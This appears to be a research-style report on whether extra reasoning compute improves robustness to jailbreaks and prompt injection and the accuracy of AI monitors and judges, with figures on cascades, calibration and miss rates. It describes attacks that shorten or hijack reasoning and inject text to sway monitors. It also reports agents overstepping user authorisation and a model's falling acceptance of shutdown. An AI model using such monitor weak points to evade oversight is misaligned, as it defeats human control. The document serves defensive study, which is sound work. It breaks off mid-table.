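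The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If the policy is unclear, someone has to decide what it permits. If the grader is wrong, regrading the answers might reveal a benefit that didn't appear in the original scores. Or many of the answers may have violated the policy despite the extra reasoning. The paper gives examples but doesn't report how many of the successes were of each kind. Policy experts could estimate this by regrading a sample from each level of compute.

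The StrongREJECT result supports the mismatch explanation because more compute helped there even though the grader was the same. The team had checked that the original requests violated OpenAI's policies, but an attacker can rewrite a request into one that the policies allow.

The automated attacker may have been stronger because it adapted and the known jailbreaks did not, but that is probably not enough to explain the difference. The same attacker also worked on the rule-following task, which the team counts among the clear tasks where compute helped.

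### What human attackers achieved

A trial with human attackers gives a partial check, because expert judges rather than the automatic grader assessed the results against OpenAI's policies. Forty testers tried to get prohibited answers about erotic content, illicit behaviour, extremism and self-harm from o1-preview at five levels of compute, without knowing which level they faced. They continued until they had 20 successful attacks at each level, and the team then tried each attack on the other four levels.

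| Compute level | Average attempts per success | Implied chance per attempt | Transferred attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 11.0 | 9.1% | 36% |
| 2 | 16.8 | 6.0% | 30% |
| 3 | 15.6 | 6.4% | 21% |
| 4 | 15.9 | 6.3% | 20% |
| 5 (highest) | 22.6 | 4.4% | 19% |

Testers needed about twice as many attempts at the highest level as at the lowest, so the success rate per attempt fell from about 9% to 4%. But each average comes from only 20 successes. If every attempt at a given level were equally likely to succeed, an average of 16 attempts would have a standard error of about 3.5. The differences between levels 2, 3 and 4 could therefore easily be due to chance, and the rise from 15.9 to 22.6 could be too. The gap between the lowest and highest levels is about twice its standard error.

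The success rate of transferred attacks plateaus at level 3. There were 80 attacks at each level, so 21%, 20% and 19% correspond to about 17, 16 and 15 successes. Almost all of the improvement came from the first two increases in compute.

Even that improvement may be overstated, because the levels faced slightly different attacks. Level 1 faced attacks that testers had found at levels 2 to 5, while level 5 faced those from levels 1 to 4. Attacks that worked on level 1, the weakest version, are probably less powerful on average, which would make level 5's test easier. Only 20 of the 80 attacks differed between these two levels, so this is unlikely to explain the whole drop from 36% to 19%.

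This trial suggests that compute offers some protection against misuse when the grading follows the actual policy. Testers still obtained real violations at every compute level, so not every success against misuse requests was a grading error. Halving the chance of success is useful, but an attacker who can keep trying would still get through.

### Reasoning that attackers cut short or waste

If a model's robustness depends on reasoning, an attacker can target the reasoning. The OpenAI team found an input that made its models reason less than usual. Adding it to a many-shot attack raised the attack's success rate, much more on o1-mini than on o1-preview. The team tried only one such input, so others might work better on o1-preview. Most of the other attacks did not noticeably shorten the reasoning, so this effect is unlikely to explain the other results.

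A model can also reason unproductively for a long time. At each requested level of compute, the team compared the 5% of runs that used the most compute with runs of median length. Attacks succeeded more often on the unusually long runs at every level except the lowest.

This does not necessarily contradict the main finding that more reasoning helps. That finding compares reasoning levels that the experimenters chose. Within a level, the length of the reasoning depended on the input, and an input that confuses the model could both prolong its reasoning and make the attack succeed. Cutting the reasoning short might therefore not have prevented the failure.

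Attackers can produce such runs deliberately. The automated attacker sometimes got the model to use its compute on something unrelated to the policy. Researchers have also studied inputs that provoke needlessly long reasoning to run up costs, as in *From Role Prompt to Infinite Thinking* (2026).

Operators can at least see when a model uses unusually little or unusually much compute. Zaremba and colleagues suggest flagging runs that use unusually little, and operators could also flag unusually long ones. In a monitoring system, either would be a good reason to check the item again. According to a summary published with the paper, OpenAI's *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), the team did not try to teach the models to use their compute wisely. Such training might make long reasoning more productive.

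### Do the results hold for later models?

Both o1-preview and o1-mini are now several generations old. OpenAI describes its September 2026 flagship, GPT-6 Astra, as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, which is itself much newer than o1. Later studies have tested parts of the original finding, with mixed results.

The closest replication, *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025), tested 12 open reasoning models with budgets from 100 to 16,000 tokens. It cut off reasoning at the limit and prompted models to continue if they stopped early. QwQ-32B ignored injected instructions about 35% of the time with the smallest budget and 75% with the largest. Its success rate at protecting a secret in its prompt rose from about 60% to 80%. Refusal rates for harmful requests barely changed. Qwen3-8B, for example, refused about 70%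 of them at every budget.

This split resembles the one in OpenAI's results, and Wu and colleagues also suspect that ambiguity explains it. In the injection test, their prompts told the model not to follow other instructions, so it had a clear rule to apply. But the injected instructions were ordinary, unrelated requests that no attacker had refined. A budget of 100 tokens also stops a reasoning model almost as soon as it starts, so part of the gain may come just from no longer interrupting it. The team found the opposite trend when it counted harmful text in the reasoning itself, which matters if attackers can read that reasoning.

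A large public competition showed less benefit from reasoning. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports 1.8 million attempts by almost 2,000 participants to make 22 models violate their instructions. Turning on reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet only marginally more robust, and longer reasoning made a negligible difference to o3-mini's robustness. The paper describes its evidence on inference-time compute as inconclusive.

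Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 gives more recent results from prompt injection tests with extended thinking on and off. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded without additional safeguards.

| Model and setting | With thinking | Without thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 0.41% |
| Opus 5, computer use | 0.54% | 0.39% |
| Opus 5, browser | 3.70% | 4.30% |
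| Sonnet 5, coding | 0.31% | 0.29% |
| Sonnet 5, computer use | 2.25% | 6.04% |
| Sonnet 5, browser | 0.93% | 1.01% |
| Opus 4.8, coding | 7.03% | 17.44% |
| Opus 4.8, computer use | 7.14% | 6.21% |
| Opus 4.8, browser | 31.5% | 17.8% |

Thinking lowered attack success in four of the nine comparisons and raised it in five. Most differences are small. The two largest are both for Opus 4.8, where thinking more than halved the success of coding attacks but made browser attacks much more successful. The choice of attacks may partly explain these differences, because a mode would look weaker if red-teamers had developed the attacks mostly against it.

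Moving from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 reduced attack success by at least a factor of four in every setting, with or without thinking. Turning thinking on had a smaller and much less consistent effect.

Robustness can also vary widely between models at the same effort setting. In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) attacked two OpenAI models at medium reasoning effort. Their attacks succeeded within ten tries in 45.0% of cases against GPT-5.6 Terra and 93.8% against GPT-5.6 Luna.

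Training seems to matter more in current models. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests on its cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and credits new training techniques. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), which analyses a competition with 13 models, also finds that robustness depended more on model family and training method than on capability.

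The original experiments may still be correct despite these results. OpenAI's o1 models had received no adversarial training for the tasks, so they had more to gain from extra reasoning, and newer models may already get most of the benefit at low effort. But the evidence does not support assuming that raising a current model's reasoning effort will make it much harder to attack.

### From defending a task to supervising another system

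Zaremba and colleagues compare their models to judges, who apply the law to particular cases but don't write it. The researchers tested only how well the models applied clear rules, and concluded that the models can do better when they have enough time to think.

The comparison makes the experiments sound closer to AI supervision than they were. The tested model was deciding how to carry out its own task, whereas a monitor has to decide whether another system's conduct breaks a rule. The team lists four conditions that a model must meet to respond safely under attack:

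1. It can separate the parts of its input, such as instructions and data.
2. A specification states what is allowed and how to resolve conflicts.
3. The model knows that specification.
4. The model can apply it to particular cases, including unfamiliar ones that an attacker has created.

The experiments show that compute helps with the fourth condition, but only partly. They don't address the other three, which can also fail in monitoring. Zhong and colleagues' monitor missed one exploit until they described it. On safety items, a written rubric helped one of Jayarao and colleagues' small judges more than thinking did.

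A monitor also needs evidence of the harm, which isn't on the list. The models in OpenAI's experiments always had this evidence, because every attack was in the input. But a monitor may be reading a record that contains no trace of the misconduct, as in most of the implicit cases that Duzan and Stickland studied.

A model can also resist an attack without recognising it, simply by solving the problem and ignoring the marked passage. But a monitor is supposed to report suspicious text, so a monitor that ignores it has failed.

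The experiments also didn't measure anything like a false-alarm rate. A model that refused every misuse request would have earned a perfect robustness score. Zaremba and colleagues note that more compute generally improves performance on ordinary tasks, so blanket refusal probably doesn't explain their results. But they don't report how often longer reasoning led a model to refuse harmless requests, which an operator would need to know before using the same setting on a monitor.

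The findings apply most directly to a monitor that is under attack. An agent's record may contain text meant to influence the monitor's verdict, written by the agent or picked up from a web page. Like the models in the mathematics and web tests, the monitor must do its task while ignoring instructions in the material it reads. Longer reasoning could plausibly help it ignore them.

That benefit has a ceiling. Let *d* be the monitor's catch rate when nobody interferes with it, and *h* the share of those catches that injected text turns into misses. If the injected text never helps the monitor, then:

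catch rate under attack = d × (1 − h)

Suppose d is 60% and h is 40%, so the monitor catches 36% of harmful items under attack. If longer reasoning lowers h to 10%, the catch rate rises to 54%. Even if reasoning removes the interference completely, the catch rate can't exceed 60% unless reasoning also helps the monitor find harms it would otherwise miss. OpenAI's experiments provide evidence about h but almost none about d.

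Anthropic's browser tests do include separate supervision. Its auto mode checks material before the agent acts on it and uses a classifier to block dangerous actions. With thinking on, these safeguards cut the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to 0.08%, or one success in 1,290 attempts. With thinking off, the rate with safeguards was also 0.08%. The safeguards mattered far more than the agent's own reasoning in this test. But Anthropic did not vary how much compute the safeguards used, so the result can't show whether a monitor that reasons for longer would catch more.

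## Where do the gains flatten or reverse?

Giving a supervisor model more compute can raise its accuracy by smaller and smaller steps, leave it unchanged or lower it, depending on the model and the task. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) tested judges that mark proofs as pass or fail. GPT-OSS-120B's agreement with the reference marks rose from 72% at minimal reasoning effort to 84% at extra-high effort. Gemini 3.1 Pro's agreement was 84.0% at both its default and high settings, although the high setting used about four times as many reasoning tokens and cost four times as much.

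Gains usually shrink as the token budget grows because the easy items in a mixed set stop improving early, leaving fewer items that can still improve. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) found that the best budget on MATH-500, a mathematics test, was about 1,000 tokens for the easiest problems and 7,500 for the hardest.

Accuracy can also fall after that. In the same study, R1-32B, a DeepSeek reasoning model, was right 54% of the time when it used 6,000 to 8,000 tokens and about 48% of the time when it used 12,000 to 16,000. The decline was nearly the same whether the model reasoned for that long on its own or the researchers forced it to. Harder problems take longer, which could explain the decline in the unforced runs but is less likely to explain it in the forced ones.

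A simple model can produce all three curves. Let *A* be a judge's current accuracy, *f* the chance that some further reasoning fixes a wrong verdict, and *b* the chance that it breaks a right one. Then:

change in accuracy = (1 − A) × f − A × b

More reasoning stops changing a judge's accuracy when that accuracy equals f / (f + b), where f is the share of wrong verdicts it fixes and b is the share of right verdicts it breaks. If f is 10% and b is 2%, the break-even accuracy is 83%, so a judge that starts at 60% improves and one that starts at 95% gets worse. Gemini 3.1 Pro seems to have already been at its own break-even accuracy. Ten of its 200 verdicts changed at the high setting while its agreement stayed the same, so it must have fixed five verdicts (about 16% of its wrong ones) and broken five (about 3% of its right ones).

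The chance that further reasoning corrects a wrong verdict (f) probably falls as reasoning continues, because the mistakes that remain are the hard ones. The chance that it overturns a correct verdict (b) may not fall with it, in which case accuracy would rise and then decline. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports that reasoning models often show this inverted U. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) describes how a model can reach the right answer, abandon it while checking it, and then follow a longer, incorrect line of reasoning.

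### Tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built tasks to bring out *inverse scaling*, where performance gets worse as a resource increases, in this case the length of reasoning. They tested nine reasoning models, including Claude Opus 4, o3 and DeepSeek R1, and varied reasoning length in two main ways.

In the controlled version, the researchers asked for more or less reasoning by giving a token budget and using phrases such as "think harder". For OpenAI's models, they used the built-in effort setting instead. In the natural version, they mentioned no budget, collected five answers to each question and compared the shorter ones with the longer. The natural comparison keeps the question the same, but it can't show that length caused the errors, and neither can the comparison with OpenAI's unusually long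 runs.

| Task | Effect of longer reasoning | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Counting two objects, with irrelevant mathematics in the prompt | Opus 4 fell from nearly 100% to 85–90%; R1 fell from 70% to 30% in the natural version with five distractors; o3 was more stable | The model tried to use the irrelevant numbers |
| The same, with irrelevant Python code | Opus 4 fell to about 80%; o3 improved in the controlled version; R1 barely changed | The model analysed the code |
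| Predicting students' grades from their habits | Opus 4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini got worse in the controlled version; others were mixed | The model gave more weight to poor predictors |
| Logic puzzles with many linked clues | Mixed in the controlled version; clear declines in the natural one | The model tested too many possibilities and doubted sound deductions |

The counting questions were trivial, and the answer was always two. For example, one prompt stated that you have an apple and an orange, added some statements about probabilities, and asked how many fruits you have. In their reasoning, models often moved from the distracting details to the simple answer and then back to the details.

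Gema and colleagues also wrote trivial questions that resembled famous paradoxes. One gave the odds that two people in a room share a birthday, then asked how many rooms there were. The models recognised the birthday paradox and tried to apply its solution. OpenAI's o3 did better when the prompt contained more distractors, apparently because the distractors hid the resemblance.

These declines are far from universal. On standard arithmetic tests, the models stayed accurate with longer reasoning. Most of the 15 sets of questions about attitudes relevant to AI safety showed weak or noisy trends. The clearest exception was a set about being switched off. With more reasoning, the share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers that accepted being switched off fell from 60% to 47%, while o3's share rose slightly. Stated attitudes are weak evidence of monitoring skill, but the result is a reason to test a monitor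 at the effort setting it will use.

### Which of these failures could a monitor share?

Distraction is probably the most relevant failure for monitors. An agent's record may contain hundreds of ordinary commands and one that matters, and a monitor that tries to use all of them could raise a false alarm or miss the real problem. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) compared answers of naturally varying length on four existing benchmarks. Without distractors, longer answers were more accurate on two benchmarks and less accurate on the other two. With distractors chosen to be hard to ignore, longer answers were less accurate on every benchmark and for every model. Distractors also made the models use more tokens, so the pattern may arise partly because models write more when they are confused.

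The grades task resembles a monitor's task of deciding how much weight to give each sign of misconduct. Hours of study had the strongest correlation with grades (0.73), and Opus 4 relied on them most when it answered without reasoning. With longer reasoning, it gave more weight to sleep and stress, which sound plausible but predicted grades less well. A monitor could likewise give too much weight to an odd file name. Worked examples largely solved the problem for grades but may not for monitoring, since examples of cheating made Zhong and colleagues' strongest monitor worse.

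The logic puzzles somewhat resemble checking a long series of actions against several permissions. The paradox questions suggest a different risk, that a monitor will match an action to a familiar pattern and stop looking at what the agent did.

Monitoring leaves more room for reasoning to help than the counting task did. The models correctly answered nearly every counting question that contained irrelevant mathematics with little or no reasoning, so more reasoning could do little but lower their accuracy. A monitor looking for subtle harms misses many of them at first, and more reasoning could correct some of those errors. The same distractions could lower or raise b's contribution to the total, but a steep decline like the one in the counting task is less likely.

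### Overconfident scores and the alarm threshold

Many monitors give a score, such as a probability of harm, and raise an alarm when it exceeds a threshold the operator chooses. Scores are *calibrated* if they match real frequencies. For example, about 70% of the items scored 0.7 should be harmful.

Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, tested a related skill by asking models to guess how confident experts were in 300 statements from Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reports. The experts' confidence levels were removed, and the models chose from four options. The table shows Gemini 2.5 Flash's results at different reasoning budgets.

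| Reasoning budget | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| None | 41.7% |
| 64–192 tokens (best result) | 45.0% |
| 768 tokens (worst result) | 35.7% |
| 24,576 tokens (maximum) | 41.7% |

Each figure has a standard error of almost 3 percentage points, so the early gain could be due to chance. The later fall is less likely to be, although comparing the best and worst of many budgets exaggerates its size. On a second dataset, about whether substances cause cancer, accuracy fell from 66.9% to 62.4% as soon as the model began to reason and was 62.2% at the maximum budget.

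The model also became more overconfident. It overstated the climate experts' confidence by 6% without reasoning and by 21.3% with a budget of 384 tokens. For the cancer data, the figure rose from 15.6% to 35.6% by 320 tokens. This is only indirect evidence about a monitor's scores, because a model can overstate how sure experts are without being too sure of its own verdicts.

Letting the models search the web helped far more than reasoning did. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 48.7% to 89.3% with search, and Lacombe and colleagues conclude that access to evidence is the main constraint. That is plausible, but the published reports print the confidence level next to each statement, so the models may sometimes have found the answer online.

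An overconfident monitor can still work well. If every score rises but the items stay in the same order, the operator can raise the threshold and catch as much harm with no more false alarms. But a threshold set at one level of reasoning effort may not suit another. For example, if 1% of harmless items score above a threshold of 0.8 at low effort and 5% do at high effort, switching to high effort produces five times as many false alarms on the same traffic.

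Scores that bunch at the top are a worse problem, because no threshold can separate items with the same score. Suppose a monitor gives a score of 0.99 to 60% of harmful items and 5% of harmless ones. An operator who can tolerate only a 1% false-alarm rate has to set the threshold above 0.99, and then the monitor catches none of those harmful items.

*Reasoning's Razor* (2025) tested models that reasoned before classifying text as unsafe or as containing invented facts. The models looked accurate when judged by their own verdicts, but they caught a much smaller share of the problem texts when the threshold was set to allow only 1% false alarms.

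| Task | Catch rate, plain verdicts | False-alarm rate, plain verdicts | Catch rate at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe text | 76.9% | 15.3% | 13.8% |
| Invented facts | 82.9% | 17.3% | 35.4% |

Every detector catches less at a stricter threshold, so these drops alone don't show that reasoning caused them. Tracking the scores token by token gives better evidence. On items the models wrongly flagged, the probability they gave to the wrong verdict rose during the reasoning until it was close to 1. At that point, a threshold can barely separate false alarms from correct detections.

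An operator could get a more graded score by taking several readings and using the share that raise a flag. This would help only to the extent that the readings differ, because correlated errors would still produce unanimous false alarms.

### Agents that keep working, and answers they can't pick out

A monitor with tools can gather new evidence as it works, which should delay any plateau. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026) used 496 tasks in search, coding, reasoning and tool use to test whether agents benefit from working longer. When an agent tried to finish, the researchers told it to continue until it had used a set budget. The budget covered the agent's whole working history, including tool results.

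Most agents improved at first and then levelled off or got worse, and some fluctuated from the start. To locate the plateau, Li and colleagues compared results on the same tasks at successive budgets. For each increase *k*, they calculated a lower bound on the gain:

C_k = d_k − z × s_k × √((N − n) / (N − 1))

Here d_k is the average gain per task, s_k is its standard error, z sets the confidence level (about 1.64 for a one-sided 95% bound), and the square root adjusts for sampling n tasks from a larger set of N. The plateau begins at the budget reached by the last increase with C_k above zero.

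For Qwen3-235B on search tasks, each step in the token budget from 64,000 to 112,000 brought a significant but shrinking gain, and the step to 128,000 brought no significant gain. This puts the plateau at about 112,000 tokens, though the test used 189 tasks with one run each and could have missed a small further gain. Many tasks also switched back and forth between solved and unsolved as the budget grew.

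In a test with two models, scores still eventually levelled off or declined when the agent summarised its progress or received feedback from GPT-5. The feedback did raise scores, especially in coding.

Parallel runs were limited instead by how well agents could choose among them. Four runs solved about 50% more tasks than one, counting a task as solved if any run succeeded. But an agent has to submit one answer. Agents tried choosing it by judging each run, comparing runs in pairs and taking a majority vote, and none of these methods matched that gain. Li and colleagues call the shortfall a *verification gap*.

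Running an agent several times helps less if it can't reliably pick out a correct run. Suppose one run solves 40% of tasks, and at least one of four runs solves 60%. If the agent picks a correct run 70% of the time when there is one, it solves 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% of tasks, a gain of two percentage points for four times the compute. The same difficulty arises when a monitor reads an item many times and has to decide which of several flagged issues is real, as Heelan had to do with o3's reports on the Linux kernel.

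GPT-5 was generally worse at accepting correct runs than the agents were when judging their own work. Li and colleagues suggest that models find their own solutions easier to assess. GPT-5 may instead have been stricter. The self-assessment score counted only correct runs, so a judge that approved everything would have scored 100%. If the researchers scored GPT-5 the same way, its result doesn't show that it was worse at telling correct runs from incorrect ones.

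### Reasons that come after the verdict

Longer reasoning can't correct a verdict if the judge uses it only to defend a decision it has already made. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tested for this in five judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Most of the tests used pairs of summaries that a single model had written to mean the same thing, so neither should have been preferred. The researchers then added irrelevant cues, such as a label naming the kind of system that had written each summary, padding or a more confident tone.

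The study compared three ways of judging summaries: giving a direct verdict, assessing the summaries against four criteria, and writing notes with quotations, then scoring the summaries from those notes alone, without changing them. The table shows the range across the five judges.

| Method | Verdict changed after the labels were corrected | Shift towards the padded summary | Shift towards the confident summary |
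|---|---|---|---|
| Direct verdict | 76–85% | 4–11 points | 4–11 points |
| Four criteria | 76–82% | 9–14 points | 8–14 points |
| Notes first | 5–22% | 0–2 points | 0–2 points |

Asking the judges for criteria made them more susceptible to padding and confidence, which they could present as completeness and fluency. Having them write down the evidence first made them much less susceptible. A misleading label often changed the explanation a great deal even when it didn't change the verdict, which is another reason not to treat the explanation as a record of how the judge decided.

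The experiment is weaker evidence about reasoning length. The prompt with four criteria still asked for the verdict before the explanation, so the judge may not have reasoned any more before deciding. Judges that wrote notes first also declared many more ties. Ties were correct for these pairs, but declaring more of them would make any judge look resistant to cues. Tapwal and colleagues report no confidence intervals and tested only summaries.

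The results suggest that the order of reasoning and verdict matters. Reasoning may repair this fault if it comes before the verdict and stays tied to quotations, but after the verdict it mostly adds justification. A monitor could therefore collect the relevant passages before scoring them. This works less well when there is little to quote. Duzan and Stickland's monitor, for example, caught fewer implicit influences when it had to quote first.

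### Text that merely looks like reasoning

The reasoning a judge reads may also sway it. In *Towards Evaluating Fake Reasoning Bias in Language Models*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) showed pairs of answers to 17 models, adding text that resembled reasoning but gave no good reason. Some additions were a phrase such as "let me think" between the two answers. Others were a short or long argument for the wrong answer.

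The short phrases lowered accuracy by as much as 10% to 15% on the most vulnerable human-preference datasets, and typically by 2% to 9% on factual questions. On preferences, o1's accuracy fell from 79% to 65%. Among the fake arguments, a brief claim that experts favoured the wrong answer lowered accuracy more than an elaborate one.

When the researchers added the short phrases, ordinary models were more stable than reasoning models. With fake arguments, reasoning models did better than ordinary models on factual questions but worse on preferences. In their visible reasoning, models sometimes copied the fake argument almost word for word and treated it as their own.

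These comparisons are between different models, so training could explain the differences. When Jayarao and colleagues tested one model with thinking on and off, thinking usually made it less sensitive to irrelevant cues. The models in the fake-reasoning test also answered with some randomness, so some verdicts would have changed even without the fake reasoning.

Laddha and colleagues report a better-controlled case, although their instructions changed along with the token limit. On GSM-Plus, a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-3B graded 96.0% of answers correctly with a 10-token limit and 85.5% with a limit of 8,192. They found that its errors with the longer limit were concentrated on solutions with partly correct reasoning but a wrong final answer. The judge followed the student's steps and accepted the conclusion, even though it had the correct answer for comparison.

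Asking a judge to reflect improved accuracy only on some tasks. Wang and colleagues tested one prompt that warned models about fake reasoning and another that told them to reconsider. On chemistry questions, the prompts raised accuracy by 6% to 10% when the added fake reasoning was a short phrase. On a preference dataset, they gave ordinary models no consistent gain and lowered reasoning models' accuracy by up to 8%. A judge has something to check an argument against in chemistry, but often not when judging preferences. A monitor that reads an agent's explanation of a suspicious action will be closer to the preference case unless it can check the explanation against files or logs.

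### Have the limits moved?

Most of these declines appeared in models released in 2025 or earlier, and training can change how long a model reasons productively. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) argues that training methods give models different "reasoning horizons". Some models can sustain long chains of reasoning on hard problems, while others do better with short chains regardless of difficulty. The token count at which one model performs best therefore doesn't reliably predict where another will peak.

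Newer models still show both large gains and flat results. *Late but Valuable* (2026) tested Claude Haiku 5.5 on decisions about whether to accept or continue, and it chose the best final action in 668 of 1,200 cases with thinking and 74 without. That gain came from turning thinking on, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro's flat result on proofs came from increasing an already substantial amount of thinking. The smaller gains that Zhang and colleagues found for larger judges are consistent with this pattern.

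Operators may also have less control over reasoning length than they did. According to the proof-marking study, Claude Opus 4.7 sets its own reasoning length and does not accept a manual budget. If such models stop at about the right point, the operator loses little. But a harm that looks routine may get too little reasoning, as with the RACER router.

### When should more compute help?

Taken together, these cases suggest three conditions under which extra compute should help a monitor or judge:

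1. The evidence is present in what the model reads or can look up.
2. The rule is clear enough to settle the verdict.
3. The model's errors vary between runs.

An operator can check each condition on a sample of known misses. To check the evidence, someone who knows about the harm can look for the passage that reveals it. If there isn't one, the monitor needs a fuller record. To check the rule, two people can apply it separately to the same items. If they often disagree, the rule needs work first. To check the errors, the operator can run the monitor several times on each miss. If it catches the harm in some runs, such as two out of ten, it is able to detect it. If it misses the harm every time, the operator may need a different model, different instructions or a higher effort setting.

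Varied verdicts help only if the system can recognise the better one. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) argues that extra compute in general works best when it produces varied, relevant attempts and something reliable can evaluate or combine them. Without a reliable way to do that, the monitor has the same verification gap as Li and colleagues' agents.

The three conditions are a rule of thumb, and the counting task is an exception. It met all three: the evidence was in the prompt, the rule was clear and the errors varied between runs. Longer reasoning still made Opus 4 worse, because its quick answers were already right. A majority vote over several quick readings would have avoided most of that decline. So even when all three conditions hold, an operator still has to test whether longer reasoning or repeated short readings help more.

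## How much reasoning can a monitor afford on real traffic?

Researchers usually test a monitor on a few hundred items and can give each as much reasoning as they like. An operator who has to check a million items a day has a limited budget and may also have to stop a harmful action before it takes effect.

Suppose the operator can use an average of 600 tokens per item. A 10,000-token check catches 95% of the harms in the items it reads, but the operator can run it on only 6% of the traffic. If the operator picks those items at random, the monitor catches 0.06 × 0.95 = 5.7% of all harms. A 500-token check that catches 80% of harms does far better because it can read every item, so the long check is worth using only if the operator has a way to pick out the items most likely to be harmful.

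### What a cascade saves and what it loses

Suppose the quick check in a cascade reads every item, using 500 tokens on each, and flags 1% of them for a 10,000-token check. The average cost per item is:

500 + 0.01 × 10,000 = 600 tokens

Reading everything at length would cost 10,000. If the quick check catches 80% of harms and the long check catches 95% of those passed on, together they catch:

0.80 × 0.95 = 76%

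The other 20% of harms never reach the long check. If the operator gave the long check 100,000 tokens and it became perfect, average use would rise to 1,500 tokens per item, but the catch rate would rise only to 80%. Loosening the quick check could be a better use of tokens. If the quick check flagged 5% of items and caught 90% of harms, the cascade would use an average of 1,000 tokens per item and catch 85.5% of harms.

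The loss is worst for subtle harms. Suppose five-sixths of harms are obvious, and the quick check catches 90% of those but only 30% of the subtle ones, for an overall rate of 80%. The cascade then catches 28.5% of the subtle harms, and more reasoning in the long check cannot raise that above 30%. A cascade therefore skips reasoning on many of the items that need it, much as the RACER router might.

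An operator could measure this loss by sending a random sample of unflagged items to the long check. Sampling one item in 1,000 would raise average use by only about 10 tokens per item. But if 10 items in a million are harmful, the sample would almost never contain one, so the operator would have to plant test cases instead.

### A deployed cascade with published error rates

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports the company's own measurements of a cascade that approves or blocks its coding agent's actions. File reads and edits inside the project skip the check. For riskier actions, such as most shell commands, Claude Sonnet 4.6 first answers with a single token, block or allow, under instructions to err towards blocking. If it answers block, it rereads the material and reasons before deciding. Only the final instruction changes, so the system can reuse most of the computation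 from the first reading.

| Test | Quick filter alone | With reasoning on flagged actions |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on 10,000 real actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses on 52 real cases of overstepping | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses on 1,000 synthetic data leaks | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Reasoning removed about 95% of the false alarms, but it also cleared some harmful actions that the filter had caught. Of the 52 real cases, the filter missed about three and the reasoning stage cleared five or six more. Most of the misses therefore came from the stage with more compute, the reverse of the worked example, because Anthropic had tuned the filter to flag so much. With only 52 cases, the 17% miss rate has a standard error of about 5 percentage points.

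In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. A request to clean up a proposed code change, for example, doesn't authorise overwriting the project's shared history. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the prompt but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. It doesn't report trying different lengths of reasoning.

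The 52 cases came from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The set excludes overstepping that nobody noticed, so the miss rate for subtle cases could be higher.

A later improvement came mainly from giving the classifier more context. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into recorded coding sessions. After Anthropic added information such as whether a repository was public, the classifier's miss rate on the attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

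Anthropic also compared the classifier with people. Each of 1,053 paid testers saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary approval requests, and 13.6% refused it. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 requests, while the classifier's stayed flat. This is evidence that a monitor can keep checking every request without getting worse over a session, but the commands were too plainly dangerous to show whether it can spot subtle harms.

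### Where other deployers spend their compute

The first stage that takes the least compute is a *probe*, a small classifier that generates no text and reads a model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes anyway. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a system in which a probe screens all traffic for jailbreaks and passes suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier. This system adds about 1% to compute costs, down from 23.7% for the previous version, which had no such cascade. Over a month of traffic, it refused 0.05% of harmless queries.

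Many false alarms from the probe are acceptable because a flag leads to another check, not a refusal. United Nations University's *From catching bad words to understanding bad intent* reports that the probe flags about 5.5% of exchanges. If that figure and the refusal rate come from similar traffic, the later check clears about 99% of the exchanges it receives.

OpenAI combines small, fast classifiers with a reasoning model called Safety Reasoner. For biology and self-harm, classifiers tuned for a high catch rate select the relevant content, and Safety Reasoner compares it with a written policy. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of two open models built on the same approach, reports that safety reasoning accounted for as much as 16% of total compute in some recent launches. OpenAI often starts a launch with stricter policies and more compute, then adjusts the policies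 as it learns about the real risks.

A specialised model can do the long check with less compute. In OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*, the 20-billion-parameter safeguard model had F1 scores of 82.9% and 79.9% on two public sets of moderation examples. The 120-billion-parameter version scored about the same (82.9% and 79.3%), and GPT-5 with thinking was close (79.8% and 81.0%). But OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can beat the safeguard models. Reasoning from a policy is most useful where such examples don't exist, as with a new kind of harm.

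OpenAI extended its monitoring for agents in August 2026. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes activation classifiers that run on every token a model generates and pass concerns to automated investigators, which use progressively more compute. The investigators read the agent's tool use, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of activity. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it covers. If a monitor used as much compute per token as the agent, it could process 20,000 tokens for every 100,000 the agent generated, enough for two of the long checks in the example above.

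The table sets out what the companies report about their own systems and which results their posts leave out.

| System | Coverage | Timing | Not given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's auto mode | Actions other than routine reads and project edits | Before the action | Delay per check |
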